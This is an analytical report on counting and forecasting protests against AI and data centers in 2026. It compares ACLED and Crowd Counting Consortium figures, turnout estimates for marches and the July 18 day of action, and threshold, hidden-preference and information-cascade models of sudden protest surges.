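The figure of "thousands" comes from the climate group Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), in which one of the group's media volunteers describes marching "with thousands of other people". The volunteer doesn't explain the figure. It is almost certainly wrong, because PauseAI was promoting the march as the largest of its kind and had every reason to mention thousands of people if they had been there.

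CCC doesn't cover Britain, but its rules show how much one vague word can change an estimate. "A couple of hundred" would become 200 and Extinction Rebellion's "thousands" would become 2,000, giving a midpoint of 1,100, more than three times PauseAI's own figure. Without Extinction Rebellion's account, the highest estimate would be 500 and the midpoint 350. A median would be safer here than a midpoint because one extreme report can't change it much.

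The choice matters even more for growth. PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind eight months earlier drew about 60 people according to the online roundup of AI protests, or "a few dozen" according to Transformer, which CCC's rules would turn into 36. The doubling time is

T = t / log₂(N₂ / N₁)

where t is the time between the two protests, here eight months, and N₁ and N₂ are their sizes.

| Figure for the London march | Growth from 60 people | Growth from 36 people | Doubling time, from 60 people |
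|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.3-fold | 5.6-fold | 4.6 months |
| 300 | 5-fold | 8.3-fold | 3.4 months |
| 500 | 8.3-fold | 14-fold | 2.6 months |
| 2,000 | 33-fold | 56-fold | 1.6 months |

If growth from 60 people continued at the same rate for another eight months, the lowest estimate would lead to a march of about 670 people and the highest to one of about 67,000. The tenfold difference between the estimates would become a hundredfold difference between the forecasts. Two protests are too few to establish a trend, and these two aren't quite alike, because the second included Pull the Plug's supporters as well as PauseAI's.

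The evidence best supports a range of 200 to 500 marchers, with about 300 most likely. Biggs also recommends thinking in orders of magnitude (powers of ten), because conflicting estimates often have the same order of magnitude. The two figures for the Million Man March differ by 600,000 people, but either would make it one of the largest demonstrations in American history. Every credible figure for the London march is in the hundreds, and both figures for the earlier protest are in the tens, so turnout did grow, although the rate is uncertain.

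Orders of magnitude are too coarse to show smaller changes, such as a rise from 300 to 900. To measure those, researchers should use the same kind of count each time, such as PauseAI's own count of marchers, and should never compare a peak crowd with a total for the whole day. The same applies to later marches and to the day of action in July 2026, for which researchers have to add together the crowd sizes at many sites.

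## What the counts show about protest against AI

Americans held close to 75 demonstrations against data center construction in the first four months of 2026, over 40 percent of them in April, according to the May edition of ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026). ACLED counts a demonstration only after a source has reported that it took place. ACLED also has no obvious stake in the dispute, whereas many of the other figures for 2026 come from campaigners or companies.

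### January to April 2026

Forty percent of 75 is 30, so January, February and March together had at most about 45 demonstrations, or 15 a month. April had about twice as many. If each demonstration had been equally likely to fall on any day in the four months, the expected number for April would be about 19, with a standard deviation of

√(75 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 3.8

April's 30 demonstrations are about three standard deviations above the expected 19, a difference that would occur by chance well under once in a hundred tries. But protests cluster, because residents who oppose a project may rally several times. If a typical dispute led to three rallies, the 75 demonstrations would come from only 25 disputes, and April would be 1.7 standard deviations above the expected number, which is much weaker evidence of a rise.

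April also brings better weather, Earth Day and local elections. A comparison with April 2025 would help show whether the increase was seasonal. ACLED's overview describes "a sharp rise in demonstrations" but gives no data center figure for 2025.

According to ACLED, data center demonstrations roughly equaled anti-Trump demonstrations in April, mainly because the latter had fallen to about 30. On March 28 alone, opponents of President Trump held more than 2,400 demonstrations for the third "No Kings" day of action, ACLED reported in its April overview. The April comparison therefore makes the movement against data centers look larger than it was.

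ACLED recorded 3,167 American demonstrations on all subjects in March and 789 in April. The March count was 127 percent higher than February's, which implies about 1,400 in February. The 75 data center demonstrations were less than 1.5 percent of the total for those three months, even though that total leaves out January.

The Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) would probably show more demonstrations against data centers than ACLED does. It logged roughly 44,000 protests, half of them in support of immigrants, in the first 16 months of Trump's second term, or about 2,750 a month, according to *New Data Shows Number of Pro-Immigration Rallies Has Escalated* (Phillips, 2026). ACLED recorded more than 23,000 in about 14 months, or some 1,650 a month, according to GZERO Media's *Who's protesting in 2026?* (2026). ACLED's total may leave out the No Kings protests of March 28, but adding them would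 still leave CCC's monthly rate about one and a half times as high. If the same ratio held for data centers, CCC would have about 115 demonstrations where ACLED has 75.

Researchers can check this with the claim filter on the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) dashboard, which also charts weekly tallies. They should search for "data center", "data centers" and "datacenter", because a search for an exact phrase could miss the plural. They should also find out how CCC confirmed each event, because CCC says it adds events submitted by the public only after confirming that they took place, but doesn't say the same about events from organizers' calendars.

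ACLED expected data center demonstrations to increase before the November midterm elections. Protests continued into the fall. *At Least 39 Data Center Measures Will Be on the Ballot* (Brown, 2026) includes a photograph of people rallying on October 7 outside the Utah County Administration Building in Provo against a proposed zoning ordinance for data centers. One sign also opposed Flock, a company whose cameras read license plates.

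ACLED reported that anti-Flock protests surged in August to more than double their previous high. Flock uses AI to analyze images from its cameras, so a researcher could reasonably include it in the list of AI firms for the broad definition. Including Flock would add a separate movement to the count and might make August look like a peak in protest against AI.

### The day of action on July 18, 2026

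HumansFirst organized the first nationwide day of action against data centers on Saturday, July 18. Its chair and co-founder, Amy Kremer, announced the protests a month ahead, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). Kremer had been a leader of the Tea Party, a right-wing populist movement that emerged in 2009, and helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

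*US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (Volcovici and Baertlein, 2026), a Reuters preview, reported plans for protests in at least 125 locations. The next day, Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) gave a total of 142. Reuters doesn't name the source of this number, but it was most likely HumansFirst, which coordinated the protests and whose spokesman answered questions about turnout.

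A total higher than the number announced is unusual, but late sign-ups could explain it. Texas went from 16 planned protests on Friday night to 18 in the final count, and California went from 7 to 8. If the total of 142 came from a list of sign-ups, it could include protests that never happened.

Other outlets further changed the numbers or the wording around them when they repeated them. KSL's *Data center protests go national as backlash grows*, a copy of the Reuters preview, kept the planned figure of 125 but changed "Protesters will rally" to "Protesters rallied". A hurried coder could mistake this for a report that 125 protests took place. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* mentions "120 construction projects across 37 states", apparently a garbled version of an early count of 120 protests.

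ACLED's counts for two No Kings days suggest how many of the 142 it might confirm. The ACLU (2025), a co-sponsor, claimed over 2,100 events for the first day, and ACLED confirmed more than 1,600.

| Day of action | Events claimed or widely reported | ACLED's count | ACLED's count as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Kings, June 14, 2025 | over 2,100 | over 1,600 | 76% |
| No Kings, March 28, 2026 | over 3,300 | over 2,400 | 73% |

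At a rate of about 75 percent, ACLED would confirm about 105 of the 142. Some of the gap may arise because ACLED merges demonstrations in the same city, which would matter less for a day with so few sites. But tiny rallies are less likely to be reported at all.

No one has published a national count of participants. The HumansFirst spokesman told Reuters that none was immediately available, but that the group was "thrilled with the turnout". Local organizers said that fewer people than expected had come in some rural areas and in major cities such as Atlanta. Reporters and other observers gave figures for a few sites:

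| Place | Crowd | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, Georgia | About a dozen | A volunteer at the event, to Reuters |
| Tyler, Texas | About a dozen | Reuters |
| Charles Town, West Virginia | 12–15 | Steidler, an observer |
| Kenilworth, New Jersey | Dozens, in heavy rain | The New Republic |
| Imperial County, California | About 50, in extreme heat | A local organizer, to Reuters |

The Charles Town figure of 12 to 15 people comes from a critic of the protests, Steidler, in *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*. He argues for building many more data centers, so he had a reason to report a low number, but his figure is similar to the crowds in Atlanta and Tyler. He saw a German television crew and apparently no other press. Without his article, a coder might have found no American report of the protest.

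Counting "dozens" as 24, as CCC's rules do, the five crowds average about 22 people, which gives a national total of about 3,200 across all 142 sites. The total would be 1,700 if every site had drawn a dozen people and 7,100 if every site had drawn 50. The five sites aren't a random sample, and one unreported crowd of 2,000 would raise the estimate by more than half. Still, the trade publication CoStar News (2026) was probably right that "thousands" took part, though only a few thousand.

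The data center protests drew far fewer people than No Kings, whose organizers claimed at least 8 million participants for March 28, or about 2,400 per event. No Kings had about 23 times as many events as the data center protests but roughly 2,500 times as many people. Even if the No Kings organizers claimed twice the true number and every data center rally drew 50 people, No Kings would still have been more than 500 times as large.

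No Kings also had far more organization behind it. Coalitions of dozens of groups had staged a day of action every month in the first half of 2025, while HumansFirst gave its supporters one month to prepare their first. Protests against American military intervention in Iran are a more modest comparison. ACLED recorded more than 90 of them in the first week of March 2026, which exceeded the total number of data center demonstrations in four months, but still judged that the war had not been a particularly strong driver of protest.

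### Showing a day of action in a time series

The 142 protests on July 18 were nearly twice as many as ACLED recorded against data centers from January to April, and almost a quarter as many as the 599 demonstrations it recorded on all subjects in June. A shared date can produce more protests in one day than local disputes do in months because people don't have to wait for a local event to prompt them. Residents usually rally when a company proposes a site or a board schedules a vote. HumansFirst set one date for everyone, so people could protest even where no decision was pending.

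Eva Cardona, the first-time activist who organized the rally in Tyler, told Reuters that she was alarmed by unregulated AI and wanted to do more than post on Facebook. The rally drew a dozen people, which was enough for Tyler to be added to the list.

Protests in other movements also cluster on a few days. The Crowd Counting Consortium found that most environmental protest activity in the United States from 2017 through Trump's first term took place on a handful of days. All the peak days were part of national or global climate campaigns.

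A monthly chart should therefore separate the day of action from local protests. In this invented example, local protest hardly changes:

| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local protests | 35 | 40 | 38 |
| Protests in the day of action | 0 | 142 | 0 |
| All protests | 35 | 182 | 38 |
| Separate calls to protest | 35 | 41 | 38 |

The total rises fivefold in July and then falls by 79 percent, so a newspaper could report a surge of protest one month and a collapse the next. The last row counts the day of action as one call to protest. It shows how often someone called for protest but not how many towns responded, so a chart needs the other rows too. Stacked bars, with the day of action in its own color, would show all of this except the number of separate calls.

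Removing the day of action completely can also mislead. Suppose ten local groups had already planned July rallies and moved them to July 18. The chart would show only 30 local protests in July, and local opposition would seem to have weakened. To detect such shifts, researchers can look for an unusual dip in the weeks around the date or check whether each site had a local dispute.

A day of action on another subject can also distort the count. Some No Kings demonstrators on March 28 protested the war in Iran, and ACLED reports that these events roughly doubled the month's total of anti-war demonstrations in a single day. If a few hundred No Kings rallies included a speech about data centers, a coder who recorded every demand would find a large surge in AI protest that no AI group had organized. Labeling each event with its campaign would let researchers separate these cases later.

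### Protests over AI itself

Activists have also protested against AI development in 2026, in San Francisco and in London, where a few hundred people marched in February. ACLED's figure of 75 covers only demonstrations against data center construction, so it would leave out a march on an AI company's office. A handful of such protests a year is too few to show a monthly trend.

Under the narrow definition, which covers only protests whose stated demand concerns AI itself, the 2026 total depends mostly on how coders classify the July 18 protests. In the announcement, Kremer called for protest against data centers and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them". A lenient coder could take this as a demand about AI and add up to 142 events to the narrow count. But the demands Reuters lists are a transparent development process, protection of resources and environmental health, benefits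 such as well-paid union jobs, and accountability for developers who break promises. None of these would limit AI. Kremer and some local organizers didn't even support moratoriums on data centers.

The rule that counts only what organizers ask for puts the day in the broad count alone, though individual rallies might still meet the narrow definition. The Kenilworth rally would not, because people there shouted "We want water, not AI!", which opposes AI but doesn't propose regulating it. The rally in Tyler would meet the definition if Cardona's flyers asked for regulation.

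This decision also affects tests of intercoder reliability. If coders apply the organizers' press release to every site, a single reading of it determines the coding of 142 rows. Two coders who read it the same way would appear to agree on 142 judgments, although each had made only one. A fair test would count the press release once and then compare how the coders handled sites with their own flyer or statement.

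A September protest in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, is harder to classify. Demonstrators stood outside the Carolina Inn, where technology executives were meeting. One demonstrator, a former teacher named John Montavon, told Fortune (2026) that he was not against technology but questioned whether the people inside should determine how AI develops. His objection concerns control over AI, which is close to the narrow definition. But he spoke for himself, so the event counts as narrow only if the organizers made a similar demand.

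### Protest outside the United States

Nearly all the available counts are of American protests. CCC doesn't collect protests in other countries, and although ACLED's overview also covers Canada, it gives a data center figure only for the United States. In *The data center fight is going global*, Rogers (2026) describes communities around the world uniting against data centers and sees this as a new direction for climate action. The article appeared in Waging Nonviolence, which covers such movements sympathetically. A report of this kind can show that opposition exists in many places, but not how fast it is growing.

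Organizers' claims are another rough indication of how widely protests against AI have spread. By mid-November 2026, Down With Data Centers, a campaign planning an international weekend of action for January 2027, claimed support in nineteen countries on four continents. A country counted if somebody there had agreed to take part, so the figure is weak evidence of how many protests have happened in those countries.

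ACLED's worldwide dataset offers the best chance of a comparable series for Europe, Latin America or Asia. Researchers would have to search its event descriptions for every spelling of "data center", since ACLED uses both "data centers" and "data centre". They would also have to read the results, because protesters in another country may name a company, a river or a power line without mentioning a data center. Until someone does this, a chart of known AI protests by country will mostly reflect where researchers have looked.

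### Violence

On April 6, 2026, an unidentified attacker fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilor, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson was at home but unhurt. ACLED reports the shooting in the same overview as the demonstrations, but it belongs in a separate series of attacks, not in the demonstration total.

ACLED described the shooting as a sign of an immediate and growing risk to local officials and data centers. The attack shows that the danger is real, but a single incident can't show that it is growing. Testing that would require a list of threats, sabotage and attacks over several years, with a rule for establishing motive. The note makes the motive unusually clear in this case. If a construction site burned and nobody left a message, coders would have to wait for the police findings or record the cause as unknown.

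The shooting may also have raised the count of peaceful protests. It happened early in April, the month in which recorded demonstrations doubled. An attack on a councilor is likely to make editors more interested in data center disputes, so some rallies later that month may have entered the data as a result.

### Blocked projects, opposition groups and ballots

The most widely quoted figures on opposition to data centers count disrupted projects and opposition groups, not protests. Data Center Watch reported that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, from January through March 2026. That was the highest number for any quarter since it began tracking in 2023, according to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026). Data Center Watch also counted 833 active opposition groups in 49 states, more than twice as many as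 before. 10a Labs, the AI intelligence firm that runs Data Center Watch, may benefit if its customers see opposition as a serious risk, so an independent check on the figures is especially useful.

According to Liberty Nation, a separate count by Heatmap News found that nearly 100 projects met local resistance in the same three months and about 20 of them were dropped. The two compilers may define a project differently, but together their numbers suggest that most of the 75 projects were delayed, not canceled. A short delay to a $2 billion project can add as much to the $130 billion total as canceling it would.

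Some headlines dropped this distinction. Stan (2026) describes all 75 projects as blocked in the title, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, but as "blocked or delayed" in the summary. Outlets also disagree about the cause. In their headlines, Ars Technica credits protests and Stan credits grassroots groups, while Tom's Hardware attributes the delays to official bans. A project can also stall because of a lawsuit or a lack of electricity. To show that protest made a difference, researchers would have to compare these projects with similar ones that drew no protests.

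Data Center Watch argued that the record quarter reflected a "structural shift" rather than a temporary spike. It reasoned in part that legislative sessions had made regulation less certain. But many state legislatures meet mainly in the first months of the year, so this cause is partly seasonal. A high number in the third quarter, when most are out of session, would be better evidence of a lasting change.

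The growth in opposition groups is a more direct sign of organization. In a June article on construction delays, Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher named Vila was struck by how much the groups themselves had grown. National organizations such as Greenpeace and the NAACP were backing a coalition of 500 groups. Adding these to the 833 could count many groups twice. A count can also keep rising after some groups have stopped organizing, unless someone regularly checks which ones are still active.

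ACLED's figures imply at most about 45 demonstrations in the quarter. For the same quarter, Data Center Watch counted 833 groups and Heatmap counted nearly 100 contested projects. That is fewer than one recorded demonstration for every two contested projects, and at most about one for every 18 groups. ACLED surely missed some rallies, but most of the opposition must have taken forms that don't count as demonstrations, such as speaking at hearings, suing or lobbying officials.

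Some of the opposition to data centers has since moved to ballots and legislation. Brown counted at least 39 ballot measures on data centers in eight states for 2026. In Festus, Missouri, a town of 12,000, voters removed all four incumbents on the city council after the council approved a data center. According to Tom's Hardware, more than 69 jurisdictions had banned data centers by July, and Seattle and New York State had passed one-year moratoriums. These successes could reduce the number of protests, because residents have little reason to rally against a project their county has already banned.

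### Growth, coverage and building sites

More protests will take place if companies propose more data centers, even if people are no more inclined to protest than before. ACLED cites more than 4,000 operating data centers in the United States and another 3,000 planned or under construction. Seventy-five demonstrations in four months is 2.5 for every 100 sites planned or under construction. Suppose that in the same four months a year earlier there had been 1,500 of these sites and 38 demonstrations. The number of demonstrations would have roughly doubled, while the rate per site would have stayed about the same.

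The doubling matters to a county official who wants to know how many rallies to expect, but the rate per site is more useful for studying whether opposition has hardened. Researchers need a consistent list of proposals to calculate that rate, and published totals vary widely. Liberty Nation reports more than 1,000 data centers in the planning phase, which would give about 7.5 demonstrations per 100 sites. Its total may differ from ACLED's because ACLED includes centers already under construction.

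New building sites are a poor explanation for the rise within 2026, because companies can't have doubled the number of sites between March and April. Changes in coverage are harder to rule out. If newspapers had been reporting 46 percent of these protests, as in Madison, they could have doubled the count without any increase in protests by reporting nearly all of them, but such a large change within a few weeks is unlikely. The most plausible explanation for April is a real increase in protests combined with somewhat better coverage, and the season may have contributed.

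The number of data centers in an area does not fully explain where protests took place on July 18. Loudoun County, Virginia, has the highest concentration of data centers in the country and, according to Steidler, had no protest that day. Texas had the most protests, with 18, but it is also the second most populous state. Georgia, with 11, and Indiana, with 7, each had about one protest per million residents, compared with about 0.6 in Texas and 0.2 in California.

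Opposition has spread well beyond the building sites. Bove (2026) reports in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* that only 8 percent of opponents live near a data center, but ACLED cites a Pew finding that 42 percent of Americans live within five miles of an operating or planned one. The two surveys must have measured nearness differently, since opponents are unlikely to live so much farther away than everyone else. Asking people whether they live near a data center, for example, would miss those who don't know one is nearby.

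Opposition to data centers seems to be more widespread than participation in protests. Polls in May and June found that about seven in ten Americans opposed having a data center in their area. If 3,200 people took part on July 18, that was roughly one adult in 80,000. The dozen people at the Atlanta protest had traveled from smaller Georgia towns where companies are building the largest data centers, so a map would show the protest in the city rather than in the places most affected.

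There is good evidence that data center protests increased during 2026. ACLED's count rose in April, and witnesses with opposing views of the movement saw protests on July 18, when HumansFirst held the first national day of action on the issue. The growth since 2025 is probably real too, because opposition groups multiplied and more projects ran into trouble, but these measures don't show by how much protests increased. For protest over AI development itself, the best evidence of growth is still the larger turnout in London, but two marches in one city don't establish a trend.

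## Why sudden surges of protest are hard to foresee

Most Americans oppose having a data center in their area, but very few of them protested on July 18. If one opponent in a hundred had turned out, about 1.8 million people would have protested, without anyone changing their mind. Social scientists have several explanations for why such surges are hard to foresee.

### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, assumed that people decide whether to join a riot or a strike partly by looking at how many others have joined. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before the benefits of joining, as that person sees them, exceed the costs.

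In Granovetter's example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, someone would still break the window, but nobody would be willing to be second, so the riot would end with one rioter. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter suggests that newspapers would blame the full riot on a crowd of radicals and the broken window on one troublemaker.

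The same could happen with a proposed data center. Suppose forty residents of one town have thresholds from 0 to 39, and forty residents of a neighboring town have the same thresholds, except that one person's is 4 instead of 3. Forty people would rally in the first town and three in the second, although a poll would find forty opponents in each. ACLED would record one demonstration in each town.

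The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. If the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the result depends on how spread out they are. With a standard deviation just below 12.2, about six people join. Just above it, nearly all of them do.

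Chance also affects who is in the crowd. Suppose a city has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99 percent, and random groups of 100 gather on different evenings. In 37 percent of these groups, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody acts. In another 14 percent, one person acts and nobody follows. At most one person therefore acts in more than half of the gatherings, even though the city's population never changes.

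Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) tested how much this matters in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* by simulating crowds of 100 people with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, a quarter of the crowds grew to include nearly everybody and the rest failed. When people mistakenly joined too early or held back about 3 percent of the time, practically every crowd grew to full size within 25 rounds. A few early joiners were enough to keep a crowd growing where gaps between thresholds would otherwise have stopped it.

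This is a serious objection to the idea that protest is always unpredictable, but it applies mainly to large groups. Groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before, and many zoning disputes involve roughly ten neighbors watching one another. Errors also made some outcomes harder to predict, because in groups with too few people willing to go first, someone who joined early by mistake occasionally set off a protest that could not have happened in the exact model.

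### Hidden preferences

People's thresholds can't be observed until they act, and under a dictatorship their opinions can be hidden too. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) distinguishes private preferences, which people would express in a secret ballot, from public preferences, which they express in front of others. People who hate their government may praise it as long as the opposition looks weak, and their praise makes the opposition look weaker to everyone else.

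In Kuran's model, a person sides openly with the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here x is the person's private preference, from 0 for the government to 1 for the opposition, and S is the share of people whom that person expects to support the opposition in public. F and f are the social rewards for siding with the opposition and the government, and each reward grows with that side's support. N is the satisfaction of being honest. If all three are straight lines with the same slope, the condition becomes S > 1 − x. Someone with a private preference of 0.9 will support the opposition in public if they expect more than 10 percent of people to do so. If everyone had a preference of 0.6, they would all vote against the government in a secret ballot, but nobody would oppose it openly until they expected more than 40 percent of people to do the same.

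Kuran used this to explain why revolutions surprise even people with excellent information. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In early 1917 Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like himself wouldn't live to see the revolution in Russia, which came that February. Such revolutions look inevitable afterwards because people reveal the grievances they had been hiding, and historians can use those grievances to explain what happened.

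Kuran gave the same explanation for why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments later in 1989 came as a surprise. By hiding their dislike of these governments, people had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

### What the crowds in Leipzig revealed

East Germany had not had a mass demonstration since 1953, when the government violently suppressed a revolt by 500,000 people. Then, in 1989, people in Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row, from September 25 to December 18 (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*). The first four crowd sizes below come from a local museum, Runde Ecke Leipzig (*September 25, 1989*, *October 2, 1989* and *October 9, 1989*), and the fifth is in *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*, from German History in Documents and Images.

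| Monday in 1989 | Estimated crowd | Growth since the previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 25 | 5,000 | | Runde Ecke Leipzig |
| October 2 | Up to 20,000 | 4-fold | Runde Ecke Leipzig |
| October 9 | At least 70,000 | 3.5-fold | Runde Ecke Leipzig |
| October 16 | 120,000 | 1.7-fold | Runde Ecke Leipzig |
| October 23 | 250,000 | 2.1-fold | German History in Documents and Images |
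| November 6 | More than 300,000 | 1.2-fold, over two weeks | Lohmann |

The Berlin Wall fell a few days after the largest march. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann, 1994) interprets the marches as an information cascade, a process in which people learn from what others have already done. People who had stayed at home saw from each crowd how many others were discontented, and some joined the next march. The marches, 42 in all, continued into 1991 and slowly died out as people had less to learn from them. Crowds can therefore shrink because people already know how widespread the discontent is, even if they still care.

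In models of this kind, a crowd has the most influence when it is larger than people expected. Five thousand marchers when everyone expected none may change more minds than 100,000 when everyone expected 150,000. Moderate protesters also have more influence than known radicals, because people learn nothing new when known radicals protest.

People's expectations of one another can decide the outcome of a protest even if their grievances stay the same. In a small model from Lohmann's 1997 essay, ten people can overthrow a regime if at least three of them act. Success is worth 1 to each of them. Each has a private cost of acting, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and acts only if that cost is lower than the chance that exactly two others act, which would make their own action decisive. If they all expect nobody else to act, nobody does. If they all expect one another to act with a probability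 of 4 percent, each does act with that probability, and the same is true of 28 percent. The revolt succeeds less than 1 percent of the time in the first of these two cases and 57 percent of the time in the second.

The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp used surveys from 1990 to argue that East German protesters had overestimated their chances. Lohmann objected that by 1990 the protesters knew they had won, which could have changed how they remembered their expectations. Opp replied that surveys were a much better guide to protesters' actual attitudes than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions. Both have a point, but Lohmann's objection means that researchers who want to know what opponents of AI expect of one another have to ask them before a protest.

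### Testing the argument on AI

Hidden preferences are a weaker obstacle to forecasting protest against AI than they were to forecasting protest in East Germany. Americans who dislike data centers have little reason to hide it, and newspapers publish polls on the subject. East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research ran anonymous polls too, but Lohmann notes that the public was largely unaware of the results. Hidden preferences may still matter among people with something to lose, such as an engineer at an AI company who privately wants the company to slow down.

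Polls about data centers don't show who would attend a protest, or how many neighbors each opponent expects to join. *Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) measured such expectations among 1,510 adults in Germany's four largest cities before a climate strike on September 20, 2019. The median guess was that 20 percent of those surveyed would join the rally in their city, but only 11 percent later said they had. Even in a democracy with plenty of polls, people overestimated one another's willingness to protest by almost a factor of two.

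The researchers also gave randomly chosen participants information that changed their guesses about turnout. On average, expecting turnout to be one percentage point higher made a person 0.67 points less likely to join. This is the opposite of what happens in the threshold model, probably because people free-ride, staying home when they think enough others will go. If most opponents of data centers behave like this, growth in protest will tend to slow itself, and sudden surges will be less likely than the Leipzig marches suggest.

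The effect of expected turnout may depend on the movement. ECONtribute describes research in which left-wing activists were 5.8 percentage points more likely to demonstrate if they expected a high turnout on their own side, while right-wing activists were 6.1 points less likely. Opponents of data centers include former Tea Party organizers and climate activists, so news of a big crowd may not bring more of them out.

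People also seem to learn something different from turnout in a democracy. In *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) told Germans how many people had attended large climate demonstrations. This increased their belief that the movement could be effective but didn't change their environmental attitudes or how they planned to vote. Polls have already shown that opposition to AI is common, so a large crowd would mainly show that opponents can organize, and a small one could show that they can't. The tiny rally in Atlanta on July 18, for example, may have persuaded some local opponents that protesting was pointless.

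### Organization and openings

The threshold model does not include organizers, who are central to the resource mobilization theory that sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald set out in 1977. They reasoned that discontent is common in every society, so the amount of protest depends more on money, staff, volunteers and existing groups. Political opportunity theory, which Charles Tilly and Sidney Tarrow helped develop, puts more weight on openings such as a split among officials, a powerful new ally, a lower risk of punishment, or a decision that protesters can still influence.

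East Germany's protests fit an explanation based on political openings better than one based on organization. Lohmann cites research finding that Mikhail Gorbachev's rise in the Soviet Union had made protest there less risky. But according to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (Opp, Voss and Gern, 1995), no group organized the crowd of October 9. Lohmann also points to data from Italy and West Germany in which total protests and unorganized protests peaked at the same time. Organization may therefore predict protest well in ordinary months but poorly during surges.

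Openings are unusually easy to find in data center disputes because local boards publish the dates of hearings and votes. But an opening can also draw people away from protest, for example into a local election like the one in Festus, Missouri. Groups can also choose methods other than protest, and they far outnumbered recorded demonstrations in early 2026, so counting them is of limited use for forecasting protest without knowing something about their plans.

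### Probabilities instead of dates

Forecasts can still be useful when nobody can predict which incident will grow into a riot. Suppose, as Granovetter did, that every street incident has a 10 percent chance of turning into a large riot. A city with one incident then has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a large riot, while a city with ten has only a 35 percent chance. Seymour Spilerman studied racial disorders in American cities from 1961 to 1968 and found that the size of a city's Black population predicted disorder much better than local conditions did. Granovetter's explanation was that larger communities may have had more incidents.

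The same calculation works for data centers. If a state has 50 disputes in a quarter and each has a 4 percent chance of leading to a rally of 500 people or more, the chance of at least one such rally is

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87

A police department could plan around that figure without knowing the town or the week. However, the calculation treats the disputes as independent, and a national event could affect them all at once. Suppose the chance per dispute is 8 percent in half of all quarters and zero in the others. The average is still 4 percent, but the chance of at least one large rally in a given quarter falls to 49 percent, and the rallies come in bunches. Forecasters who ignore this will expect too many quarters with one or two large rallies and too few with none or with several. They can find out whether they have got it right by checking many past forecasts against events.

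A day of action removes most of the doubt about timing. HumansFirst announced its July 18 protests a month ahead, and the organizers of the 2019 climate strike published the date, times and places weeks in advance. Even in Leipzig, people soon knew that the next march would be on a Monday, but not whether 20,000 or 70,000 would come. For scheduled protests, the theories of thresholds and cascades therefore apply to how many towns take part, how many people come, and whether the result encourages anyone to try again.

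### What to measure

The theories call for different data, and each kind is difficult to collect or interpret:

| Theory | What a forecaster of AI protest should measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | How many opponents in a town would join a rally of 5, 50 or 500 people | Small errors can change the predicted outcome completely |
| Hidden preferences | The gap between anonymous and public answers, especially among people who work in AI | Those with most to lose may not trust a promise of anonymity |
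| Information cascades | The turnout that opponents expect, and how far the actual turnout differs from it | A large expected crowd encourages some people and deters others |
| Resource mobilization | Active groups, paid staff, money, volunteers and planned protests | Groups may sue or lobby instead of protesting |
| Political opportunity | Dates of votes and permit decisions, splits among officials, new allies | People may use the opening to vote or testify instead |

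Thresholds are the hardest of these to measure, but Granovetter describes one attempt, by David Dozier in 1977. Dozier had records of when each woman in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. In 18 villages, he treated the order in which women adopted it as a measure of their thresholds and worked out which personal characteristics went with low or high thresholds. He then used these characteristics to predict adoption in the other five villages. The predictions were far better than those from ordinary statistical methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. The good results probably overstate how well the method can forecast, because Dozier could not have known some of the characteristics before adoption began.

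Researchers could try something similar with data center disputes by recording the order in which residents of several counties joined a local campaign, and then predicting turnout in counties where a company has only just announced a site. The predictions should use only information available before the campaign started. Researchers would also need to ask people again in each new dispute, because a person's threshold depends on the situation, and someone who wouldn't protest for a stranger's cause might be the first to arrive when the site is across the road.

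## How well statistical models have forecast unrest

Nobody can list the threshold of every person in a country, so forecasters rely on facts that governments, journalists and researchers already record, such as a country's form of government or its recent protests. They use a statistical model to estimate how often unrest followed each combination of these facts in the past, and assume the pattern will continue.

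### How an early-warning model works

Forecasters start by dividing history into units, usually one place in one period. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) uses the country-month. Its data have one row for Ukraine in January 2014, another for February 2014, and so on for up to 168 countries from March 2001.

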